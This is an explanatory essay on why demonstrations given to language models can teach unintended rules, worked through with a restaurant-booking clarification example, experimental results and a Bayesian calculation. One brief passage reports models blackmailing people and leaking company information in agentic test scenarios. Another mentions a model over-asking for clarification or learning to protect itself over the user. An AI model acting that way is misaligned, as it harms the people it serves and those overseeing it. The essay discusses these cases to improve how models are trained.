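# Making Illustrative Examples Generalize as Their Authors Intend

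## How a model can learn the wrong thing from a good example

A demonstration pairs an example input to a language model with the response that the demonstration's author wants. People use demonstrations because showing a model what to do is often easier than writing out the rule. Someone who wants product reviews sorted into favorable and unfavorable can paste in a few sorted reviews and have the model sort the rest. A company that wants its assistant to turn down certain requests politely can train it on thousands of polite refusals. In both cases, the author has a general principle in mind, called the intended principle, and relies on the model to apply it in situations that the examples do not cover.

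A model can learn the wrong thing even when every example is correct. Every example has incidental features, such as topic, length or phrasing, that its author does not want the model to act on, and the model may act on one of them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists this among the reasons why the company's models fall short of its published intentions. A model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then misbehave in situations that differ from the training ones.

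### Prompts, training data and specifications

The simplest place for a demonstration is the prompt, the text that a model receives before it answers. The model picks up the task from the examples and applies it to a new input. Its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output, do not change. Researchers call this in-context learning, and its effect lasts only as long as the examples remain in the prompt. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, suggest that it works partly because the examples help the model recognize a task from its training, and that the model may learn little from how the inputs relate to the outputs.

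Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen examples. For each demonstration, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights to make the wanted response more probable. The effect persists in every later conversation, even with no example in view. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to align a model with its developer's wishes as fine-tuning it on conversations in which it acts as intended. In one of the paper's experiments, the training set grew from 1,250 such samples to 80,000.

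Demonstrations also appear in specifications, or specs, which are developers' written documents on how a model should behave. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its own a constitution. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) observes that leading developers around the world have begun to publish specs. The examples in OpenAI's spec are short. Each has a user's message, then usually one reply that complies with the spec and one that does not, and the request is often a hard one near the boundary between the two. OpenAI keeps the number of examples small and relies on its test suites for wide coverage.

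Learning from a spec is less direct, since publishing it doesn't by itself change a model's weights. The text reaches a model when a developer puts it in the prompt, trains the model on it, or uses it to write and grade other training data. Developers also write specs for different audiences. OpenAI names humans as the main audience of its spec, while *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names Claude. Anthropic's announcement of that document, *Claude’s new constitution*, adds that the text has to be useful in training as well as state ideals. An employee can therefore misinterpret an example in a spec when building training data from it, and the model can also learn the wrong thing from that data.

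### Why examples leave the rule open

No finite set of examples determines a single rule. Suppose a model can only ask a question or proceed, and an author has shown the right choice for some requests. For ten requests the author did not cover, a rule could combine asking and proceeding in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different ways and still fit every example. Adding examples for those ten would leave the same problem for other requests, and users will always make new ones.

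Most of the 1,024 rules are arbitrary patchworks that no model is likely to settle on. The trouble comes from the few that are simple. A rival reading is a rule other than the intended one that fits the same demonstrations equally well, and Si and colleagues built their experiments around pairs of them. Write *h*₁ and *h*₂ for two rules that each give a text the label 0 or 1. The demonstrations leave the choice open when, for every example text *x* with label *y*,

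*y* = *h*₁(*x*) = *h*₂(*x*).

In the researchers' illustration, every text labeled 1 is a positive movie review and every text labeled 0 is a negative restaurant review. The labels could record the reviewer's opinion or the subject of the review. To find out which rule the model had adopted, the researchers tested it on texts where the two rules give different labels, *h*₁(*x*) ≠ *h*₂(*x*), such as a positive restaurant review. They then measured the share of the model's labels that agreed with each rule. The two shares add up to 100%, and an even split means no preference.

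With 16 demonstrations in the prompt and 1,200 test texts, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 both classified the reviews by opinion and mostly ignored the alternatives. They differed on another task, where the label in the demonstrations matched both whether one sentence follows from another and whether the sentences came from government documents or fiction. The original GPT-3 classified by the kind of text on 87.9% of the test cases, while a version with additional training in following instructions did so on 28.7%. The same procedure produced the prompts for both, so the difference came from the models' inductive biases, which are tendencies to favor one rule over another when the examples fit both. GPT-3 is several generations old and current models will have different biases, but they must have some, because the examples alone don't determine which rule to follow.

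*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a small case from a much newer model. The developers asked the model a Russian question that reads literally "How long do crows lay eggs for?", meaning to ask about incubation. With no demonstrations in the prompt, the model gave the number of eggs in a clutch. With one, it answered about the breeding season, and with two, it gave the incubation time. The developers considered this sensitivity undesirable even though they got the answer they wanted. A single question can't show how common the effect is, but here the model's interpretation changed with each added demonstration.

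Fine-tuning has the same gap. Li and colleagues wrote a set of conversations in which the model states preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could equally reflect a general liking for affordable things, a general liking for American things, or only a taste in cheese. The researchers first trained each of two copies of a small model on documents that gave a different reason for the preferences, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations. One copy then favored cheaper items in fields such as art and transportation, and the other endorsed more pro-American positions on political questions. An author could not have predicted from the cheese data alone which of the two models would result.

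### A table for Friday

The example used from here on is meant to teach a model to ask a question when a fact needed for the task is missing. A user says, "Book me a table for Friday," and the model answers, "For how many people?" This is a good demonstration because the restaurant needs to know the party size, which the model can't infer from the request or common sense.

At least three rival readings fit it. The request is short, so the model might learn to ask whenever a request is short. It concerns a booking, so the model might learn to ask about bookings. And since the only response on show is a question, the model might learn to ask always. The readings come apart on other requests:

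| Request | Intended principle | Ask if the request is short | Ask if it concerns a booking | Always ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Book me a table for Friday" | ask | ask | ask | ask |
| "How many days are there in June?" | answer | ask | answer | ask |
| A long, complete order for a train ticket, with route, time, class and means of payment | proceed | proceed | ask | ask |
| Three paragraphs of instructions for a party invitation, with no date for the party | ask | proceed | proceed | ask |

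All four columns agree on the first row, which is the only row the author has supplied. Adding a hundred more demonstrations would not help if each request were also short, incomplete and about a booking (a flight with no departure city, a hotel room with no dates), because the columns would still agree.

Real AI developers have had to write down this principle, and their versions are more careful. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has the assistant try to fill the gap from context first, and weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. Askell and colleagues want Claude to ask in cases of genuine ambiguity. Applying the principle therefore depends heavily on which missing facts count as "needed". When a developer's program asks the model to translate some code into JavaScript and return only the code, the model isn't told where the code will run, but OpenAI wants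 it to assume a likely environment and proceed.

Two of OpenAI's examples together rule out the three rival readings. When a user wants help with a Valentine's card for their husband, the model should ask about the tone and shared memories, because a generic card would be of little use. When a user asks "What are some popular colleges in Rochester?", the model should list colleges in Rochester, New York, and offer to cover a different Rochester if that was wrong. Asking which Rochester the user meant counts as a violation. The college question rules out both always asking and asking about every short request, because it is short and the model should answer it. The card rules out asking only about bookings, since it isn't a booking and the model should still ask.

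But the pair also fits other rules. Perhaps the model should ask a question when the user wants something written and answer when the user wants information. OpenAI's next example rules that out, because a user asks who is on the roster of the Giants, and without further context the model should ask which team. All three examples still fit the clumsy rule of asking before writing something personal and whenever three or more things share a name, since the replies list two Rochesters and three teams called the Giants. Nobody intends that rule, and a person would hardly think of it. OpenAI's prose about weighing downsides, together with the reader's good sense, excludes it.

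The choice of cases therefore matters more than whether each one is correct. OpenAI reorganized its spec around five values in October 2026 because, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need judgment in situations that their instructions do not address. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) objected that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so fail to teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. The objection fits the table above, since a case cannot help anyone choose among the plausible rules if they all give the same answer to it.

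### Asking too often and asking too rarely

A model over-generalizes when it carries the demonstrated behavior into cases that the intended principle does not cover. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a model that came to ask for clarification even of "What is 1+1?" A model under-generalizes when it fails to carry the behavior into cases that the principle does cover. For example, it asks how many people a restaurant booking is for, but sends out party invitations without a date. A single wrong reading of an example can cause both failures. A model that learns to ask whenever a request is short will ask for needless clarification of a question about the days in June, but won't ask about the date missing from three paragraphs of instructions.

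Over-generalization leads the model to ask needless questions, which OpenAI points out waste the user's time, but the user notices them at once. Under-generalization leads the model to skip questions it should have asked. The user then sees only a confident response, and may learn of the wrong assumption only after the model has made a payment or sent a message to the wrong person. Careless testing can also miss under-generalization. If the author tests only new restaurant requests, a model that asks questions only about restaurants gets a perfect score. To catch the problem, the author needs a far test (also called an out-of-distribution test), which uses situations that differ in kind from the training examples.

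Li and colleagues consider a more serious version of this failure. Models with alignment training have blackmailed people and leaked company information in test scenarios that differed from that training. In these scenarios, the models worked as agents, taking their own actions through tools such as email. The researchers hypothesize that demonstrations don't fully specify the intended lesson, especially when that lesson is a complex principle.

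A model can also over-generalize in a less literal way. Askell and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that learns to always recommend professional help in conversations about emotional topics, even when this doesn't serve the person. The model might generalize this to a broader trait of caring more about covering itself than about the person's needs, which could then appear in conversations unrelated to emotions. They present this as their current understanding of how training works.

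### What the author can change

In spec-conditioned reasoning, the model recalls or reads the relevant part of a specification and applies it before answering. Given the request "Book me a table for Friday", it would first turn to the principle about missing facts, then notice that the request doesn't include the number of people before asking for it.

In synthetic document training, a model is trained on generated articles, stories and memos that are written like ordinary web text and describe how the model should behave and why. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), developers commonly split one specification into separate facts or values, then generate many varied documents that each reinforce a few of them.

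Authors cannot set a model's leanings directly, but they can change five other things. First, they can change the cases. For the restaurant example, they can add a long request that lacks a date and a short one that lacks nothing, or build a contrast pair, two cases that differ in one feature and so show whether that feature should change the response. Second, they can give each case a rationale, or explanation, such as that the restaurant cannot hold a table without knowing the size of the party. Third, they can state the principle alongside the cases. Fourth, authors who train models can change the training method by fine-tuning on responses that contain their reasons, training the model in spec-conditioned reasoning, or teaching the principle through synthetic documents before any demonstration. Authors who only write prompts cannot change the weights. Fifth, all authors can change the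 tests so that a model that has learned only to ask about restaurants fails.

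## Listing what else an example could teach

An author working on a demonstration first lists every feature that could explain the response, then asks which of them a model would use by default. If the request is "Book me a table for Friday" and the reply is "For how many people?", the example has at least three possible readings: ask a question when the request is short, ask when it concerns a booking, or always ask.

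| Feature of the example | Rival reading | Request that separates it | Intended response | Response under the rival reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request is a command | Ask whenever the user gives a command | "Translate 'good morning' into French" | the translation | a question |
| The request names a day | Ask whenever a day comes up | "Which day comes after Friday?" | "Saturday" | a question |
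| The reply asks for a number of people | Ask how many people | "Send flowers to my mother," with no address | a question about the address | "For how many people?" |
| The reply is four words long | Keep every reply to a few words | "Explain how a mortgage works" | an explanation of some length | a few words |

The last two readings come from the response, which authors easily overlook because they wrote it themselves. In a larger set of examples, a feature stays on the list as long as it predicts the response in every example.

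More demonstrations of the same kind do not shorten the list. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, use an arithmetic case in which every example has the inputs 0 and 0 and the output 0. Addition, subtraction and multiplication all fit. Their theory also gives the condition under which more examples do help. For a task *t*\* that the model met in pretraining, and a large enough number *N* of demonstrations,

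|*M*(*y* | *z*) − *p*(*y* | *x*, *t*\*)| ≤ *βe*^(−*αN*) + *ε*.

Here *M* is the probability that the model gives the answer *y* after the prompt *z*, and *p* is the probability of that answer to the query *x* under the right task. The constant *ε* accounts for how far the model departs from an ideal predictor. The rest of the error shrinks exponentially with *N*, at a rate *α* that depends on the rival task hardest to tell from the right one. The result assumes that any two tasks generate different distributions of examples, so it doesn't apply to a set of only short, incomplete bookings.

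### Which feature a model uses by default

Si and colleagues' experiment with movie and restaurant reviews was one of many such pairings. They used four kinds of classification task: judging the opinion in a review, spotting toxic comments, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. In each, they set the dataset's usual label against alternatives such as length, capital letters, final punctuation or the presence of a particular word. They use the term "feature bias" for a tendency to use one feature when two predict the label equally well. The labels were the digits 0 and 1, which gave no hint of the task. The researchers averaged the results over three random sets of demonstrations.

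The original GPT-3 classified reviews by opinion rather than final punctuation in 98.3% of the test cases, rather than length in 98.4%, and rather than capitalized words in 92.0%. When the alternative was the source of the review (a film site or a restaurant site), the split was nearly even, with 56.1% classified by opinion. The version with additional training in following instructions used opinion in 92.4% of those cases.

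The two versions differed more on pairs of texts. When the label could mean either that the second sentence followed from the first or that the first contained all the words of the second, the original model labeled by word overlap in 69.5% of cases and the instruction-trained version in 39.2%. On the yes-or-no questions, the original model's labels matched the true answer in 38.2% of cases on average, and the instruction-trained version's matched in 73.4%. Si and colleagues suggest that the additional training may have included similar tasks. On toxic comments, neither model had a clear preference overall.

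A default therefore helps when the model already favors the feature an author intends. To find out what happens when it doesn't, the researchers tried four ways of steering the models toward a chosen feature. They replaced half of the demonstrations with ones that fit only that feature, used meaningful words as labels ("short" and "long" instead of 1 and 0), put an instruction at the top of the prompt, or added a stock explanation to each demonstration, such as "The review ends with an exclamation mark. Therefore, the answer is 1." The table gives the percentage of test reviews that the instruction-trained model labeled by the chosen feature rather than by opinion.

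| Chosen feature | No steering | Half the demonstrations replaced | Meaningful labels | Instruction | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the review | 7.6 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 73.6 |
| Length | 1.4 | 23.9 | 72.3 | 18.9 | 57.4 |
| Capitalized words | 1.6 | 43.8 | 12.8 | 38.3 | 44.0 |
| Final punctuation | 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.4 | about 15 | 49.5 |

Almost anything led the model to label reviews by their source, but nothing made it prefer punctuation. In the punctuation row, eight of the 16 demonstrations contradicted the opinion reading, yet the model still labeled 98% of the reviews by opinion. An author who adds correct and informative cases can't assume that the model will use them.

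The best method also depended on the model. Averaged over all tasks, an instruction to use an alternative feature raised that feature's share by 24.2 percentage points in the instruction-trained model and lowered it by 2.4 points in the original. Explanations raised it by 33.8 and 14.3 points, respectively. Features unrelated to meaning, such as length and word overlap, were the hardest to steer toward, perhaps because they are harder for models to recognize. These results cover two versions of one old model, labels with two values, and hand-picked features.

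### Later models

In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) later tested some of the same questions on stronger models (Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o and a Claude model), using toy objects with invented names. In one task, a green cube is a "dax" and a yellow sphere is a "fep", and the model has to name a yellow cube. The models generally favored shape over color, usually more strongly when they saw photographs than when they read descriptions. Descriptions that mentioned color first, such as "that has color red and shape cube", shifted the models toward color, and the reverse order shifted them toward shape. The researchers suggest that models may be picking up a human habit of mentioning the important thing first. The size of these effects, and sometimes their direction, varied with the model and the task.

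Length is less harmless than the review experiments suggest. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, Schoch and Ji (2025) gave five models of 2.7 to 8 billion parameters 16 demonstrations in which all the short texts had one label and all the long texts had the other. The models were then less accurate on test texts whose length had been paired with the other label. In Llama 3 8B, the bias began at around eight demonstrations and generally grew with more, and a difference of about three words in average length could be enough to cause it.

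GPT-3 had made almost no use of length when it could use opinion instead. The most likely reason for the difference is the tasks. Schoch and Ji report their main results on two datasets built to be difficult, one on whether a sentence follows from another and one on whether two sentences are paraphrases. When a model has trouble recognizing the intended feature, it is more likely to use an easy one such as length.

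Model size is a poor predictor of any of this. Schoch and Ji found that size had no consistent effect on the length bias in a family of models ranging from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, tested whether models from the GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 families learn the grammatical structure behind a set of examples or a superficial shortcut. Results varied widely between models, and the makeup of the training data and the supervision methods explained more of the variation than size did. Models whose pretraining data included computer code did better.

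### Rules and resemblance

Models differ in how many features they use at once, as well as in which ones they favor. A rule-based learner decides by the fewest features that account for the examples. An exemplar-based learner compares all the features of a new case with those of the examples it has seen, and gives the response from the most similar example. This difference affects which demonstrations are worth adding.

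*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) presents a test for telling the two apart. Objects vary in color and shape, but only color determines the name. Green objects are "dax" and purple ones are "fep". The learner sees one of three sets of examples and then must name a green circle.

| Condition | Examples | A rule-based learner's answer | An exemplar-based learner's answer |
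|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond "dax", purple circle "fep" | either, depending on its feature bias | either, depending on its feature bias |
| Zero shot | green diamond "dax", purple diamond "fep" | "dax" | "dax" |
| Partial exposure | green diamond "dax", purple diamond "fep", purple circle "fep" | "dax" | torn between the two |

In partial exposure, purple objects of both shapes are "fep", so shape cannot be what decides the name, and a rule-based learner drops it. An exemplar-based learner finds that the green circle has its color in common with a "dax" and its shape in common with a "fep", and has no reason to prefer either. With accuracy meaning the share of held-out cases that the learner gets right by the true rule, the two measures are:

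feature-level bias = accuracy in cue conflict − 0.5

exemplar bias = accuracy in zero shot − accuracy in partial exposure

The researchers applied the test to film reviews, with opinion as the true rule and the word "film" as the distraction. A small neural network trained from scratch scored only 19.7% in cue conflict, so it mostly relied on the word. It scored 84% in the zero-shot condition and 30.1% in partial exposure, an exemplar bias of 0.54. The extra examples made it much worse, although all of them were correct and consistent with the true rule. The same thing happened with photographs of celebrities, few of which show blond men. Networks trained to tell men from women classified blond men correctly about 60% of the time, and about 75% when the researchers removed blond women from the training data.

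The restaurant example can have this problem. Suppose an author shows an incomplete booking that gets a question and a complete booking that the model carries out. Then, to prevent needless questions, the author adds "How many days are there in June?" with its answer. These correspond to the three partial-exposure examples, with missing information in place of color and bookings in place of shape. The party invitation without a date corresponds to the green circle. A rule-based model will ask for the date. The June example makes an exemplar-based model less likely to ask, because the invitation resembles the June question in having nothing to do with bookings, although it also resembles the incomplete booking in lacking a fact.

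Whether a language model behaves this way depends on where it gets the examples and on what it learned before. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) ran the partial-exposure test on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained from scratch on artificial items. When the model learned the examples in training and stored them in its weights, it always followed the rule. When it saw them in the prompt, it split its answers between the two examples that resembled the test item, as a pure exemplar-based learner would.

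Pretraining on language changed the second result. A language model with 70 billion parameters generalized partly by rule from examples in its prompt. Models with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters were progressively less rule-based, and the smallest was in effect purely exemplar-based. Making the small artificial transformers bigger did not make them more rule-based, but training them on sequences that required a rule did. Chan and colleagues conclude that natural language, which combines a limited stock of words by rule, probably makes large models more rule-based. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) likewise concludes that pretrained networks can have entirely different biases from networks trained from scratch. The review experiments are consistent with this. The small network of Dasgupta and colleagues relied on a single word, while both versions of GPT-3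 relied on opinion when the alternative was a word such as "food".

The evidence does not establish that fine-tuning teaches rules and prompts teach resemblance. Chan and colleagues did not test how the pretrained models generalize from their weights, and the networks that Dasgupta and colleagues studied were exemplar-based even though they had learned their examples in training. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave pretrained models the same information in the prompt or through fine-tuning. The models usually generalized more flexibly from the prompt.

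### When the shown responses override the request

The reading "always ask" needs separate attention because a model that adopts it can ignore the request. Liu (2026) tested what happens when every demonstration has the same label in *In-Context Fixation*. The six models, from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, had 0.8 to 8 billion parameters and no training in following instructions. The main task was to answer "dog" or "cat" after reading a short description such as "barks, fetches sticks". With eight demonstrations all labeled "cat", the models identified at most 12% of the dogs, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced.

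Three of the models also did the task with positive and negative opinions, hot and cold things, and big and small things. Across all four tasks, uniform labels lowered their accuracy by 64 to 100 percentage points. With four animals to sort into instead of two, uniform labels still lowered accuracy from between 78% and 92% to zero.

The usual ambiguity explains part of this, since "always answer 'cat'" fits eight "cat" labels perfectly. But with seven "cat" labels and one "dog", that rule no longer fits, and the 8-billion-parameter model still identified only 42% of the dogs, compared with 86% when the labels were balanced. Liu also decoded the answer that each layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model would give if it were the last. For descriptions of dogs, the middle layers had the right answer nearly every time, but the upper layers replaced it with "cat", in line with the demonstrations.

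The effect also extends to the range of possible answers. When the demonstrations used five nonsense words as labels, the models gave "dog" a probability below 0.2% and the five labels together 42% to 67%. Liu takes this as evidence that models treat the demonstrated labels as a complete list of permitted answers. That could also be a reasonable reading of the prompt, since someone who labels animals "foo" and "vex" presumably wants those words as answers.

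A single correct "dog" example eliminated the effect when it was the last example before the question, but made no difference when it came first. Two instruction-trained models showed gaps of 52 to 87 points with plain prompts. In the usual chat format, the gap fell to 18 points in one of them and reversed in the other. The study tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about today's leading models.

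Models pick up the set of possible responses from examples more readily than a new rule for matching responses to requests. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) kept both labels in the prompt but swapped them, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and negative reviews "positive". With eight such demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B gave the swapped label for 52.6% of the texts in one review dataset and the true label for 47.4%, down from 90.4% with no demonstrations. The model no longer followed the original rule reliably, but it had not learned the swapped one either. The paper's main evidence that models cannot learn the swapped rule is an "override rate" of exactly zero, but that rate is uninformative because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the swapped label, which is impossible.

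Larger models may do better with consistent redefinitions. Tong and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 30 and 235 billion parameters on sums in which a multiplication sign stood for addition. The models' confidence in the correct digits recovered as they saw more examples, but it stayed low and unstable when the examples mixed different signs.

Copying also affects models that work as agents. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) examines prompts that contain records of earlier attempts at a task and the rewards they earned. Qwen-3.5-9B improved mainly by imitating the records, and the rewards had at most a marginal effect. On a set of programming problems, its mean reward was 0.245 with the records intact, 0.243 with them shuffled, and 0.122 with records from a different task. An author who includes a failed attempt as a warning may therefore be giving the model something to imitate.

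### Ranking the list for the restaurant example

"Always ask" should be at the top of the author's list of unintended lessons. If every demonstration ends in a question, the model has seen no other kind of response, and this condition produced the largest effects in Liu's experiments. At least one demonstration should show the model answering or proceeding. Putting that demonstration last is risky because a model that copies the most recent example may stop asking.

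"Ask if it concerns a booking" comes next, because subject matter is part of a text's meaning and GPT-3 followed the source of a review more readily than any other alternative to opinion. The reply's specific question, "For how many people?", also ranks high if it appears in every demonstration, because small models reuse wording they have seen. Final punctuation can go at the bottom, because both versions of GPT-3 almost ignored it when the alternative was a review's opinion, and no method of steering made the instruction-trained version prefer it. Capital letters belong a little higher, because the original GPT-3 followed them in 67.6% of cases when the alternative was whether a comment was toxic.

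Length is harder to rank. GPT-3 ignored length when it could use a review's sentiment instead, which is easy to recognize, but other models used length when the intended feature was difficult. Whether a request lacks a needed fact is closer to the difficult kind, because the model has to work out what the task requires and compare that with what the user wrote. Recognizing a short request is easier, so "Ask if the request is short" should stay near the top of the list until a test rules it out.

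No published ranking settles the rest, because two versions of the same model can have opposite defaults. The 70-billion-parameter model of Chan and colleagues preferred color to shape, while the later models of Allen and colleagues tended to prefer shape. An author can check a particular model with the kind of test that Si and colleagues used. For the restaurant example, ten short complete requests and ten long incomplete ones are enough to show a strong preference for length. The result holds only for that model, so the author has to repeat the test when a new version replaces it.

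## Varying surface details so that only the intended reading fits

Once an author has ranked the rival readings, the next step is to add demonstrations that don't fit them. Tong and colleagues illustrate this with cities. A prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris fits both "give the capital" and "give the largest city". For the United States, the first rule gives Washington and the second gives New York. If the two pairs are instead Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul, only "give the largest city" fits, because neither city is a capital.

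The same reasoning applies to incidental features. A model can rely on a feature only if that feature predicts the response in the examples. If every request that gets a question is short, length predicts the question. If some short requests get a question and others get an answer, and the same is true of long requests, length predicts nothing. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, write the goal as

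*P*(*Y* | *X*, *B*) = *P*(*Y* | *X*),

where *X* is a question, *B* is a cue that should not matter, and *Y* is the model's answer. Adding the cue should leave the probability of each answer unchanged.

Their experiment shows why a feature has to vary in both directions. They used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more probable, to train the model Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions. Each question came with an invented claim about which option most people choose, and the claim pointed to the right option half the time. Training raised the model's accuracy on new subjects from 70.1% to 83.3% when the claim was misleading. A copy trained only on misleading claims also resisted them well but overreacted to correct ones. The share of its answers that stayed the same when a correct claim was added fell from 90.4% to 71.2%, compared with 89.7% for the model trained on balanced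 claims.

An author who answers every short request directly, so that the model doesn't treat shortness as a reason to ask questions, risks the same mistake, because the model could learn never to ask about short requests. Balance is also not always enough. The researchers also penalized the model for following a misleading claim, and when they instead rewarded only correct answers, the results were no better than before training.

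### The restaurant example as a calculation

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of each added case. Before seeing any demonstration, a model might give a probability of 0.2 to the intended principle (ask when a needed fact is missing), 0.3 to "ask if the request is short", 0.1 to "ask if it concerns a booking", and 0.4 to "always ask". In this example, a demonstration has a likelihood of 0.95 under a reading it fits and 0.05 under a reading it does not fit. Bayes' rule multiplies each reading's probability by the likelihood of the new demonstration under that reading, then divides each product by the sum of all four so that the probabilities add up to 1 again.

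The first demonstration is "Book me a table for Friday", answered with "For how many people?" All four readings fit, so each probability is multiplied by 0.95, and dividing by their total restores the original values. The second is "What is 1+1?", answered directly. The intended principle's probability is multiplied by 0.95, giving 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. The total for all four readings is 0.32, so the principle's new probability is 0.19 ÷ 0.32, or about 59%. The third is a long request for a script that emails a monthly report to customers. It describes the report in detail but doesn't say where the customer list is, and the model asks for the location.

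| Reading | Before any demonstration | After the booking | After "What is 1+1?" | After the coding request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended principle | 20% | 20% | 59.4% | 88.0% |
| Ask if the request is short | 30% | 30% | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| Ask if it concerns a booking | 10% | 10% | 29.7% | 2.3% |
| Always ask | 40% | 40% | 6.3% | 9.3% |

A demonstration that fits one reading but not another multiplies the odds in favor of the first by 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. The probability of "always ask" rises slightly in the last column because the coding request also ends in a question. A fourth demonstration, in which the model carries out a long and complete order for a train ticket without asking anything, would reduce "always ask" to about 0.5% and raise the intended principle to about 99%.

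The calculation is useful for choosing cases because it shows, before anyone writes a proposed demonstration, which readings it would separate. But it simplifies real models, which don't have four distinct readings with known probabilities. It also doesn't account for the order of the demonstrations, which often affects a model.

### More examples or different ones

Ten more incomplete bookings would leave the intended principle at 20%, because each one multiplies all four probabilities by the same number. Repeating a useful case also soon stops helping. More simple sums, each answered directly, would make "always ask" and "ask if the request is short" less probable, but they fit the booking reading as well as the intended one. The intended principle started out twice as probable as the booking reading, so sums alone could never raise it above two thirds, and the second sum would already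 bring it to 66%.

Tong and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3 models with 30 and 235 billion parameters. In one task, they gave the model countries paired with sports and asked it to name the sport for a new country. They made two pools of ten pairs. The identifying pool used distinctive national or traditional sports, which pointed strongly to one rule. The ambiguous pool used sports that had some connection to the country, but several rules could explain the pairings. The test questions were the same for both pools. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five runs.

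| Examples in the prompt | 30B, ambiguous | 30B, identifying | 235B, ambiguous | 235B, identifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 26.5 | 42.1 |
| 4 | 15.1 | 41.0 | 26.7 | 54.2 |
| 8 | 16.4 | 55.9 | 20.2 | 60.2 |

Two identifying examples worked better than eight ambiguous ones for both models, though only barely for the smaller one. On a second task, which paired companies with people such as their founders, the smaller model scored 99.0% with eight identifying examples and 82.0% with eight ambiguous ones, while the larger model scored 84.5% and 64.8%. More identifying examples did not always help on this task, since the larger model scored 94.0% with two.

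The pools contained different pairs, so they may have differed in more than ambiguity. To isolate it, the researchers mixed their ambiguous arithmetic examples, with the inputs 0 and 0, with others for which addition, subtraction and multiplication give different remainders after division by 17. Addition was the true task, and *λ* was the share of examples that separated the three. The average evidence per example, measured as the change in the natural logarithm of the odds for addition over a rival, was

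*α* = 5.41*λ*.

When *λ* = 0, the evidence stays at zero no matter how many examples there are. Small transformers trained on such problems behaved accordingly. Their error was 6.3% with eight examples that all separated the tasks. It was 13.2% with 32 examples, even though an average of eight of them, or a quarter, also separated the tasks.

Ambiguous examples don't necessarily prevent a model from using an unambiguous one, however. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a prompt. Certain heads build a representation of the task, which in a small Gemma model was close to a weighted sum of contributions from the individual examples. When two out of three examples were ambiguous, these heads gave more weight to the unambiguous one. When none were ambiguous, the weights depended mostly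 on position, and later examples counted for more. A model can still fail to use unambiguous examples, as GPT-3 did when it continued to label reviews by opinion even though half of its demonstrations fit only the rule about final punctuation.

More copies of one kind of case could even do harm. The calculation above depends only on whether a demonstration fits a reading, but people also seem to favor the narrowest reading that fits. Peterson and Griffiths (2017) tested this tendency on a range of datasets in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*. Given the numbers 2 and 8, for example, "powers of two" is a better guess than "even numbers", because two numbers picked at random from the even ones would rarely both be powers of two.

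By the same logic, a model would suspect that an author who shows ten bookings is interested in bookings. Suppose that requests lacking a needed fact are ten times as common as requests about bookings. If the author had picked examples at random from the requests that call for a question, each further booking would multiply the odds of the booking reading over the intended one by ten. Most authors pick whatever comes to mind, but a model that has only the examples can't tell how they were chosen.

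Language models may sometimes reason this way. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-mini up to four numbers, asked which others from 1 to 100 belonged with them, and compared its answers with those of a Bayesian model. Removing the Bayesian model's preference for narrow concepts raised the divergence between the two from 0.56 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study covers only number concepts, and o1-mini matched the Bayesian model less well than people did, so the result justifies caution about narrow sets of examples but doesn't prove that they backfire.

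Choosing examples carefully may help less when a written definition accompanies them. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) describes several tests in which researchers added examples to the written definition of a criterion, and no way of choosing the examples was better than taking arbitrary ones with the same kind of label. The definition may already have ruled out most of the readings that a well-chosen example would exclude.

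### Writing the cases

The author begins with the intended feature, here whether a needed fact is missing, and combines it with each incidental feature on the list. For length, that takes four cases:

| | A needed fact is missing | Nothing is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Short request | "Book me a table for Friday": ask | "What is 1+1?": answer |
| Long request | The script with no location for the customer list: ask | The complete order for a train ticket: proceed |

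These four also rule out the booking reading, since only one of the two bookings gets a question, as does only one of the two other requests. They still fit one strange rule, which is to ask about short bookings and about long requests on any other subject. Adding a short, incomplete request that isn't a booking, such as "Send flowers to my mother" with no address, excludes that rule.

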